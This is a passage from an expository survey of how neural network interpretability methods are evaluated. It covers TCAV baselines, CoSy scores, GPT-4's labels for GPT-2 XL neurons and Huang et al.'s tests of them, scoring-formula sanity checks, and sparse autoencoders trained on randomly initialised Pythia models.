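Broden's vocabulary is another limit, because a neuron that detects something outside it scores badly however clear its role is. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of more recent vision models, also distinguishes matching a labelled concept from being understandable to people. In Bau's own check, human raters accepted the automatic labels for 71% of the interpretable neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer but only 37% in its first. They accepted labels written by people for 91% and 82%, respectively.

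### Concept vectors and random image sets

Network Dissection starts with a direction and looks for a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a concept and look for a direction. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, the researcher collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector $\mathbf{v}$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the stripes. For each zebra photo, the sensitivity to stripes is

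$$S(\mathbf{x}) = \nabla h(f(\mathbf{x})) \cdot \mathbf{v},$$

where $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the layer's activation vector and $h$ computes the zebra score from it. A positive value means that a small step towards stripes raises the score. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the fraction of zebra photos for which $S$ is positive. Unlike Network Dissection, the method therefore bears on the causal claim, because it measures an effect on the output.

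Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images will produce a concept activation vector (CAV). To guard against this, they train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random photos each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value for a vector that raises the class score as often as it lowers it. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test.

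The TCAV paper also tested its method on four networks for which it could estimate the right answer. Each network was trained on photos with a caption written into the image, and the captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. A network that relies on the picture rather than the caption should still classify photos accurately when the captions are removed, and the TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy.

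The significance test rules out results that depend on a lucky draw of random photos. It is less effective against a meaningless concept, because the concept photos stay the same in every run. If someone labels thirty random photos "stripes", all 500 vectors will reflect whatever those photos happen to share, and their average score can differ reliably from 0.5. Random concepts give a better null distribution. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares a concept's scores with those of random vectors, which come from classifiers trained to separate one random set of images from another. This shows how far from 0.5 a meaningless vector's score tends to be.

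A concept vector that scores higher than random vectors may still have the wrong label. When Kim's team sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the CEO photos included suits. A significant score for "CEO" could therefore reflect suits. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and found that it made the results for a skin cancer classifier uninterpretable. The choice of negative images also substantially affected what a vector represented. If the example photos all have stripes on the left, the vector may represent stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. Vectors for the same concept in different layers may also affect the output differently, so a result from one layer may not hold for the whole model.

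TCAV scores are also unstable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) attributes this to the random reference images, which can shift the score from one run to the next. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that collecting more images does not always help. They model the sensitivity of one image as normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples used to train the vector. The probability that the sensitivity comes out positive is then

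$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the concept really raises the class score, this approaches 1 as $N$ grows. If the concept has no influence, $\mu$ is zero and the probability is 1/2 for every $N$.

Each image's vote is therefore still random, and images that depend on the layer in similar ways will get the same vote. As a result, a single vector for an irrelevant concept can get a TCAV score near 1, which is why the reruns and random concepts are necessary. Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, which stays near 1/2 when the sensitivity $S$ is close to zero. With $\alpha = \sqrt{N}/\sigma$, the vote equals the probability that the concept's true influence is positive, assuming no prior preference for either sign.

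### Scoring labels with generated images

Later methods label neurons with free text or with a vocabulary of thousands of words. A fixed set of labelled regions can't be used to score these labels, so *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates pictures from the label. A text-to-image model draws, say, 50 pictures of "submarine", and the network processes these and a control set of ordinary photos. The score is an AUROC, here the fraction of pairs in which the generated picture activates the neuron more than the control photo does. A neuron that responds no differently to the two sets scores 0.5. A second measure divides the difference between the two average activations by the standard deviation of the activations on the control photos.

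Each output neuron in an image classifier stands for a class, so its correct label is known. Kopf and colleagues scored 50 output neurons in each of four classifiers, using both their true class names and randomly chosen ones. True names averaged 0.98 or 0.99 in every network, and random names averaged 0.44 to 0.49. On a second measure, expressed in standard deviations, true names scored 6.5 to 13.1 and random names scored −0.2 to 0.1.

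The scores for random names had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23 across neurons, so a score of 0.7 for one neuron is unremarkable. But an average of 0.7 over 50 neurons would be clearly above the baseline.

They then tested three labelling methods on hidden neurons, whose correct labels are unknown. MILAN writes a free-text description with an image-captioning model. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to choose from about 20,000 common English words and the names of the dataset's classes. INVERT chooses the dataset label that the neuron best separates from the rest. The table gives the average AUROC for 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of each network.

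| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Objects | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | Objects | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | Objects | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | Objects | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161 | Scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50 | Scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored far above 0.5 in every network. INVERT has an advantage because it selects labels by the same kind of score that CoSy uses to grade them. On CoSy's other measure, CLIP-Dissect beat INVERT in every network except ViT-B/16.

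Kopf and colleagues describe MILAN as close to random guessing. That is fair for three of the networks. In the other three (ResNet18, DINO ViT-S/8 and the ResNet50 trained on scenes), MILAN's average score is at least three standard errors above 0.5, so its labels probably contain some information. In a separate test across the layers of ResNet18, a fourth method, FALCON, also scored around 0.5. All the methods did worse in the lower layers.

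A label can score low because the image generator can't draw it well. MILAN often produces labels that are hard to draw, such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing". Such a label may be accurate and still score the same as a random one, although a label that vague isn't much use as an explanation. The baseline is also less certain for hidden neurons than for output neurons. The random names show that the scoring formula works for output neurons, whose correct labels are known, but a hidden neuron might respond more to generated pictures of any kind than to ordinary photos. In that case random labels would score above 0.5. Scoring random labels on the same hidden neurons would show whether this happens.

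### Learned directions in recent tests

The older studies compared neurons with random directions, while recent work more often compares them with directions that an algorithm has learned from the activations. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) made this second comparison with 481 participants. The learned directions came from a method that rebuilds a layer's activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns, and each direction was paired with a neuron from the same layer. Each trial showed nine images that strongly activate a unit (a neuron or a learned direction) and nine that barely activate it, and the participant chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

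In Colin and colleagues' first experiment, participants could sometimes answer without identifying what the unit responds to. If all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, for example, they could just pick the image without a monkey. In later experiments, the researchers therefore drew the strongly and weakly activating images from similar categories, which they think only partly removed the shortcut. Participants' accuracy was then 76.2% for neurons and 85.1% for learned directions in ResNet50, and 77.1% and 81.5% in VGG16, an older network.

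This changes the conclusion from 2017, since neurons may beat random directions but are not the best units available. The choice of units also affects comparisons between networks. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 with learned directions, but not with neurons. However, the experiment included no random directions, so it can't show how much of the 85.1% depends on having learned the directions. The task relies on top images, and Szegedy's comparison suggests that random directions could also score well above 50% on it.

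Similar gaps remain for SAEs trained on vision models. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted simulation scoring to images. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had one model caption each square. A language model then used the captions and a latent's activations to write a label for the latent, and predicted the latent's activations on other images from their captions. For one SAE trained on bird photos, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.35. Shuffling the captions reduced it to −0.01, which shows that the score depends on the captions' content.

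Across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset, average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though the SAEs explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations scored at most 0.16, while a type that builds its reconstruction one latent at a time scored between 0.28 and 0.43. Other common measures of interpretability did not agree with these scores, and most did not agree with each other. Some of the low scores may be due to the captions, which lose visual detail.

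The SAE in the shuffling test was also not very sparse, with about half of its latents active at any time. Shuffling captions cannot test the learning claim, which would require the same scores for an SAE with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by eye, using images from four levels of each latent's activation rather than only the top ones. The difference was not always clear.

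## GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL

In May 2023, OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote and scored the labels. Later that year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested some of the best-scoring labels on new sentences and found that they were often wrong.

### How GPT-4 wrote and scored the labels

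According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI labeled a neuron by running 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and picking the top five by the neuron's highest activation on any one token. GPT-4 read these excerpts as lists of tokens and activations, and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then used this label to predict the neuron's activations on new excerpts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

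Most neurons rarely fire, so a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported top-and-random scores, for which half the excerpts are among those that activate the neuron most and half are random. According to Huang and colleagues, there were five of each.

The vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Only about 1,700 neurons (0.6%) had labels that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI describes as accounting for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Most of these neurons were not very interesting. The thousand highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers, and scores fell with depth.

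OpenAI compared GPT-4's labels with labels written by people, which scored higher, and with a lookup table that stores the neuron's average activation on each token and ignores the context. A label that predicts activations no better than the table adds nothing beyond a list of words. OpenAI used the comparison with the table to find neurons that respond to more than single words, such as neurons for similes.

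OpenAI also proposed a score that depends on the model's output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give it as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[D(m_{s}(\mathbf{x}),\,m(\mathbf{x}))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[D(m_{\mu}(\mathbf{x}),\,m(\mathbf{x}))\big]},$$

where $m(\mathbf{x})$ is the model's normal next-token predictions, $m_s$ its predictions when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, $m_\mu$ its predictions when the neuron is fixed at its average activation, and $D$ a measure of the difference between two sets of predictions. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. It gives more weight to the activations that matter to the model, but it doesn't test whether the label describes what the neuron does to the output. It is also expensive to compute, and OpenAI mostly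 used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

### Test sentences built from the labels

Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each neuron's label and put each one into a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fires, and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fits the label. They checked the generated sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

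Precision is the share of sentences fitting the label that make the neuron fire. Recall is the share of sentences making the neuron fire that fit the label. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Within this group, OpenAI's score did not predict which labels were better, since its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because the scores were all between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range.

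As a control, the team paired the same labels with random neurons. They also trained a linear probe to predict from the activations of a group of neurons whether a sentence fits the label. The groups were either random or made up of the neurons whose own labels were closest in meaning to the label being tested.

| Neurons tested | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons with matching labels | Difference |
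|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1, with probe | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 2, with probe | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 4, with probe | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 16, with probe | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

The first row shows that the labels contain real information about their neurons. But a random neuron almost never fires on the words in another neuron's label, which makes this baseline so easy to beat that a label can do it while being wrong half the time.

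Choosing neurons by label hardly helps when the probe uses 16 of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that a group this size already includes most of the relevant neurons. That explains why the right-hand scores level off, but not why random neurons score almost as well. A probe can apparently recover most of these concepts from almost any 16 neurons in a layer, much as Hewitt and Liang's larger probes could learn nearly any labelling of words. F1 is also a generous measure here, since a probe that always answers "yes" gets 0.67 if half of the test sentences fit the label.

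GPT-4 labeled one of the 300 neurons "days of the week". The neuron fires on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, as the label predicts. It doesn't fire on "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery...", which lowers the label's precision, and it does fire in a sentence about Philadelphia, which lowers recall. Suppose the neuron fired on 12 of 20 sentences about days and on 12 other sentences that had nothing to do with days. The label's precision would be 0.60 (12/20), its recall 0.50 (12/24), and its F1 0.55, which is close to the average for all 300 labels.

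The neuron consistently fires on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it misses don't have "on" before them. A better label would be something like "what follows 'on', especially days and websites", though that wouldn't cover "every Wednesday" either.

Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fires about as strongly on "major" and "drastic" as on "minor". Huang and colleagues read 100 labels with low-recall errors and found at least six whose neurons also fired on the opposite of what the label describes. Most of the other neurons fired on something coherent but unrelated to the label, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

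Some of the errors may come from the test rather than the labels. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. If GPT-3.5 interprets a label more broadly than GPT-4 did, precision falls. Labels about spelling or word form, which leave less room for interpretation, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Vague wording is still a defect in a label, though, because people who use the label will also have to guess what it means. The test also counts any activation above zero as firing, so it penalises labels for missing weak activations that GPT-4 was not given.

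### Swapping activations between sentences

Huang and colleagues also tested the causal claim. They chose six concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels. For each concept, they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve perfectly. One task was to complete "The capital of Canada is". They then gave the neurons labelled as location neurons the values those neurons take when the prompt names another country, such as France. If the causal claim holds, this should change the answer to "Paris".

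They did this for 256 pairs of prompts per task and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. They swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer or a block of consecutive layers, choosing them at random, by OpenAI's labels and scores, or by how selectively each neuron fired on the relevant words in the test prompts.

Choosing neurons by label worked about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where the labels beat random choice but still did far worse than choosing by activation. Choosing by activation had an advantage because it used the test prompts, but its success shows that a better selection than the labels gave was possible. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons in the activation ranking produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

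This is a fair test of whether someone could use the labels to decide which neurons to edit, but a harsher test of any one label. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, so even a neuron with a perfect label would probably have failed on its own. This test also drew on labels of all scores, most of them poor, whereas the sentence test covered only labels that scored at least 0.8.

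### Why a label can score 0.8 and still fail

The main cause is the choice of excerpts. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The label has a precision of 0.5 on sentences that mention the two years equally often. But the five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is

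$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%.$$

In the other 99.5% of cases, the label gets a perfect score.

A label that is too narrow can go undetected in a similar way. Suppose a neuron fires most strongly on "minor" and less on "major". The top excerpts will all contain "minor", and the random ones will usually contain neither word. Sampling from the top also hides most of what a neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting each neuron to zero and recording the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones.

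Selecting neurons by score adds to the problem. A correlation over ten excerpts is noisy, so the 1,700 best of 307,200 neurons will include many whose labels scored well by chance. Lee and colleagues reran OpenAI's method on neurons with original scores above 0.35, and the new scores averaged 0.23. They used a weaker simulator, GPT-3.5, so the drop may not be due to chance alone.

### Adding and removing labels at random

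Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, asked which scoring formulas can detect a label that is too broad or too narrow. Their example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a recall of 1, the same as the correct label "pet", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The label "dog" has a precision of 1, because the neuron fires on every dog. IoU, the measure from Network Dissection, is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

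To test this at scale, the team started with a list of which inputs contain a concept, such as the word "the" or a species of bird. They made the list too narrow by deleting each positive entry with probability one half, or too broad by marking random other inputs as positive until the number of positives doubled. A good formula should give the altered list a lower score, and the team required a drop of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

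They tried 18 formulas on image and language models, mostly on output neurons whose correct labels are known. For ten of the formulas, the table gives the percentage of neurons whose score fell, averaged over eight settings. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Scoring formula | Half the labels removed | Number of labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 | Pass |
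| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Pass |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 | Fail |
| AUROC | 95.0 | 59.2 | Fail |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | Fail |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8 | 99.3 | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | Fail |

Cosine similarity also passed. Recall never fell when the label became too broad, and recall is in effect what people measure when they judge whether a label fits a neuron's top examples. CoSy's two measures are the difference in mean activation and a version of AUROC that takes the label as the truth and the neuron as the predictor. Neither reliably penalises a label that is too narrow.

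Most of the failures come from neurons that rarely fire. Take an ideal neuron that fires on exactly the inputs its label describes, a fraction $\gamma$ of the total, and double the number of positive labels. Half of the label's predictions are now wrong, and F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 whatever $\gamma$ is. The correlation falls from 1 to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-2\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}},$$

which is about 0.71 when $\gamma$ is small. Accuracy falls only to $1-\gamma$. For a neuron that fires on one input in a thousand, that is 0.999, because the label is still right about nearly all of the inputs on which nothing happens.

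Correlation passes the extra-labels test on all inputs but fails it on a sample of top and random inputs, so the fault was in OpenAI's sampling rather than its formula. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 at random. The extra labels go to inputs on which the neuron does not fire, so they can lower the score only if at least one of those inputs is in the sample, usually among the 25 random ones. The chance of that is about $1-(1-\gamma)^{25}$, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron fires. This is 22% for a neuron that fires on one input in a hundred and 2.5% for one that fires on one in a thousand. In simulations, the score fell in 22.6% and 2.7% of cases, respectively. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness with their example of the years.

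OpenAI's procedure is somewhat better than this suggests, because it scores every token in an excerpt. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens, which would raise the 2.5% to about 27% if the extra labels were scattered evenly. But random deletion probably overstates how well the top-and-random score detects narrow labels. It removes labels from the top inputs as often as from any others, whereas a real label that is too narrow may fit all the top inputs and miss only weaker ones.

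Real labels are not too broad or too narrow at random, so the team repeated the test on an image classifier using real categories, for example by replacing a class with the next larger category that contains it. The same formulas passed, and the team calls the results essentially identical, but some of the failing formulas did noticeably better on real categories that were too broad. AUROC fell for 52% of neurons, compared with 17% in the earlier test, and top-and-random correlation fell for 70%, compared with 47%.

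Oikarinen and colleagues treat the two tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes both, but it no longer works if 1 is added to all of a neuron's activations, even though the next layer could cancel that shift with no effect on the network. The team also compared how well each formula ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known roles. On a scale where guessing scores about 0 and the maximum is 1, correlation on all inputs did best at 0.88, while top-and-random correlation scored 0.66.

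These results support using more random text, or at least better-chosen counterexamples. The research group EleutherAI similarly says that, in other scoring methods, random counterexamples are a weak test of precision and become weaker as units fire more rarely. Oikarinen and colleagues consider oversampling the top inputs acceptable if the score then weights each input to undo the bias. They also report that no human study had yet used a formula that passes both tests. *Beyond Top Activations* proposes a cheaper way to run such studies, in which a model selects the most informative inputs to show the raters.

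### Stronger explainers or better units

More capable explainer models produced labels with higher average scores, as OpenAI had expected. The average score also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its label and revised the label based on how the neuron responded to them.

Lee and colleagues found that the gain from a stronger explainer could be small. With OpenAI's original prompt, GPT-3.5's labels for random neurons scored 0.096 on average and GPT-4's scored 0.121. A simpler prompt, which showed the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with high activations, raised GPT-3.5's average to 0.125 and left GPT-4's almost unchanged at 0.124. Changing the prompt therefore improved GPT-3.5's scores about as much as switching to GPT-4 did, and neither change raised the average far above zero. Both models are now old, and the simulator in this experiment was also GPT-3.5,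 which may have lowered the scores of good labels.

In the same study, five authors rated labels from 1 to 5 against activations shown in OpenAI's online viewer, without knowing which prompt had produced each label. For neurons with original scores above 0.35, GPT-4's labels from the original prompt received an average rating of 4.4. Labels made in the same way for such neurons had a simulation score of only 0.23, so a label can evidently look right to a careful reader and still predict activations poorly.

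Another OpenAI experiment suggests that the neurons themselves are much of the problem. OpenAI started with random directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL, had GPT-4 label each one and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to match the simulation more closely, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.718 for the resulting directions, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. GPT-4 could therefore write labels that predict activations well, at least by this lenient score, when given suitable directions.

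But the search selects directions that are easy to predict from a label, so their high scores are not evidence that GPT-2 XL learned or uses them. Running the same search on an untrained copy of GPT-2 XL would show how much of the 0.718 score depends on training.

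## Sparse autoencoders trained on untrained transformers

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, had another model label the latents, and compared the scores with those for normally trained models. In many comparisons the random models scored as well as the trained ones, and in some they scored better. The paper first appeared in January 2025, and ICLR published a revised version in 2026.

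### Five versions of each Pythia model

The experiment uses Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released the weights from before training (step 0). Heap and colleagues took five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each.

| Version | Weights in the layers | Vectors for the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, rescaled | Trained |
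| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random, rescaled | Random, rescaled |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Noise control | Trained | New random numbers at every occurrence |

"Rescaled" means the random numbers in each weight matrix have the same mean and variance as the trained numbers they replace. Training changes the size of a model's weights, which affects how fast activations grow from layer to layer. Rescaling removes that difference in weight size. On most measures, the rescaled versions were closer to the trained model than the step-0 version was.

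The noise control keeps every trained weight but gives a token a different random vector each time it occurs, so two occurrences of "dog" enter the model as unrelated vectors.

The SAEs were trained on activations from the residual stream, the running total of vectors passed from layer to layer, using 100 million tokens of web text and other sources. Each SAE kept the 32 largest activations and had 64 latents per residual stream dimension, so the SAEs for Pythia-6.9B, which has 4,096 dimensions, had 262,144 latents each. The team sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels. The main score was the AUROC from fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

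### The scores

A published summary of the results of Heap and colleagues gives these fuzzing scores for Pythia-6.9B:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained | 0.79 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | 0.87 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | 0.87 |
| Step 0 | 0.88 |
| Noise control | 0.50 |

The trained and random versions also had similar curves at the other sizes. Scores fell with depth in the 70M, 160M and 410M models but showed no overall decline in the 1B model. Scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control. Heap and colleagues suggest that each latent in a larger SAE covers less of the input, which makes it easier to describe. Vocabulary size may also matter. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the SAE for the 6.9B model has about five latents per token, while the SAE for the 70M model, with 32,768 latents, has fewer than one.

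The tie doesn't seem to come from badly chosen SAE settings. Ten times as much SAE training data gave similar results on the 70M and 410M models, and so did other dictionary sizes and sparsity levels on the 160M model. On the 1B model, the team trained a deliberately crude SAE with two latents per dimension and at most four latents active at once. Its explained variance was clearly worse, but its labels scored about as well as before. Scores did drop sharply in the later layers when the SAEs for the 1B model were trained on only a million tokens.

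### Why noise falls to chance and random weights do not

A network with random weights still treats the same word in the same way each time. If $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the vector for token $t$, the residual stream after $L$ layers is

$$\mathbf{x}_L = \mathbf{e}_t + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta_l,$$

where $\Delta_l$ is what layer $l$ adds. The vector $\mathbf{e}_t$ stays in the sum all the way up. Part of each $\Delta_l$ also depends on the current token in a fixed way, and the rest depends on the words before it. All occurrences of "papers" therefore end up near each other, an SAE can assign a latent to them, and the label "the word 'papers'" predicts that latent well. One of the latents from the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B is just like this.

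In the noise control, $\mathbf{e}_t$ is redrawn at random each time, so the activations do not depend on which word is present. This shows in the labels, one of which describes prepositions, articles, conjunctions "or other functional words". A language model writes this kind of label when the examples have nothing in common.

The control's latents may still reflect position, because the noise does not remove the model's information about it. All the examples for both of the control's published layer 28 latents come from the very start of the model's input. A label such as "the first word" might have scored above chance, but the labels list parts of speech.

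The noise control is a check on the scorer. Labels score 0.5 when the latents have no connection to the words, so lucky guessing doesn't explain the 0.87 for random weights. The noise control can't test the claim about learning, because it removes the text along with anything the network learned about it. The random-weight versions remove only the learning, and they score about the same as the trained network.

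### Latents that follow a single token

The trained and random models do differ in what their latents respond to. Heap and colleagues measure this with token distribution entropy. They take the examples on which a latent fires most strongly, add up its activation on each distinct token, and divide by the total to get a share $p_t$ for every token. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t ,$$

which is zero if the latent fires on one token only and grows as its activity spreads over more of them. The published values appear to be rescaled, since they stay below 1 even for latents that fire on many different tokens.

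The paper shows two randomly sampled latents from every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. Each figure in the following table is the average of the published values for eight latents.

| Version | AUROC, layers 0–12 | AUROC, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

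With so few latents, the AUROC averages have a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.87 could be due to chance. The difference in entropy is much too large to be explained that way. Latents in the last layers of the step-0 model follow single tokens as closely as those in the first layers. In the trained model, latents in the first layers also follow single tokens, but those in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens.

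Only the trained model has latents with both high entropy and a high score. These latents fire on many different tokens that fit one description. In the random models, a latent's label tends to score lower the more tokens the latent covers. High entropy alone doesn't indicate meaning, because the noise control also has high entropy.

Some of the published latents make this concrete. The labels in the table are shortened.

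| Version and layer | Label | Where the latent fires | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0, layer 28 | "Old", indicating age | "44-year-old", but also "Bartholdy" and "Euromold" | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included, layer 24 | The word "vegetables" | "vegetables" | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included, layer 16 | Polite expressions of gratitude | "cou", as in "couple" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
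| Trained, layer 16 | Numbers used as identifiers | Numbers in European postal addresses | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Trained, layer 20 | Parts of surnames | Surnames of actresses, such as Dunham and Jolie | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Trained, layer 28 | Fragments of words | "Procter & Gamble" | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The random layer's latent for "old" fires on those three letters wherever they occur, including inside a composer's name, so it doesn't detect whether a text is about age. The latent for addresses, however, must combine a number with the words around it, an ability that most likely comes from training.

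Entropy is still a rough measure of abstraction, and Heap and colleagues offer it only as a proof of concept. It misses latents that respond to one word in one kind of context. For example, a latent that responds to "the" in mathematical proofs but not in novels reflects some knowledge of context, but its entropy is near zero because it responds to only one word. The one-layer model with the Arabic-script latent has many latents of this kind, and one of its larger dictionaries contains over a hundred that respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts.

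### Does the sparse structure come from text or from random layers?

An SAE can reconstruct activations from a few latents only if the activations have some sparse structure, and an untrained model has not learned any. Heap and colleagues consider whether the structure is already in the text and is preserved by the random layers, or whether the random layers produce it.

The argument for survival is short. Suppose that an input is a sum of a few directions plus noise,

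$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon},$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\epsilon}.$$

The directions have changed but $\mathbf{z}$ has not, so the result is a sum of equally few directions. A random $W$ preserves this sparsity as well as a trained one does.

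Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, so the team ran an experiment. They generated artificial data from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five directions active at a time, and trained SAEs on it. To see whether an SAE had found the true directions $\mathbf{g}_i$, they matched each one to the most similar decoder direction and averaged the similarities:

$$\frac{1}{512}\sum_{i=1}^{512} \max_j \cos(\mathbf{g}_i, \mathbf{d}_j).$$

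With enough latents and a sparsity penalty in the right range, the SAEs recovered the directions almost perfectly.

They then passed the data through a small random network with one hidden layer, and did the same with Gaussian noise of equal mean and variance. The true directions are no longer known after the random network, so they compared how sparse an SAE could be at a given explained variance. Before the random network, SAEs could reconstruct the structured data far more sparsely than the noise. Afterwards the difference was small, and SAEs could reconstruct even the noise fairly sparsely. The same happened when they replaced the artificial data with GloVe, an older set of trained word vectors, although they ran that version only once.

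So random layers can make activations look sparse whatever the input. This may help explain why reconstruction scores are a poor test of learning, but it can't explain the good labels. A label predicts where a latent fires only if the latent's activity depends on the text, and a random layer fed with noise receives no text. The labels are better explained by the text's own sparse structure surviving the random network. Text is extremely sparse because each position contains exactly one of about 50,000 tokens, and a random network with fixed token vectors passes this structure on.

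### Is the scoring at fault?

Several SAE researchers attributed the paper's result to its scoring method. A latent that fires on one token is the easiest kind to label and predict, so an SAE full of such latents will get a high average score. On this view, the trained and random models tie because the test is too easy, and anyone who browsed the latents would see that the random model's are much worse. One researcher strongly expected browsing to show this.

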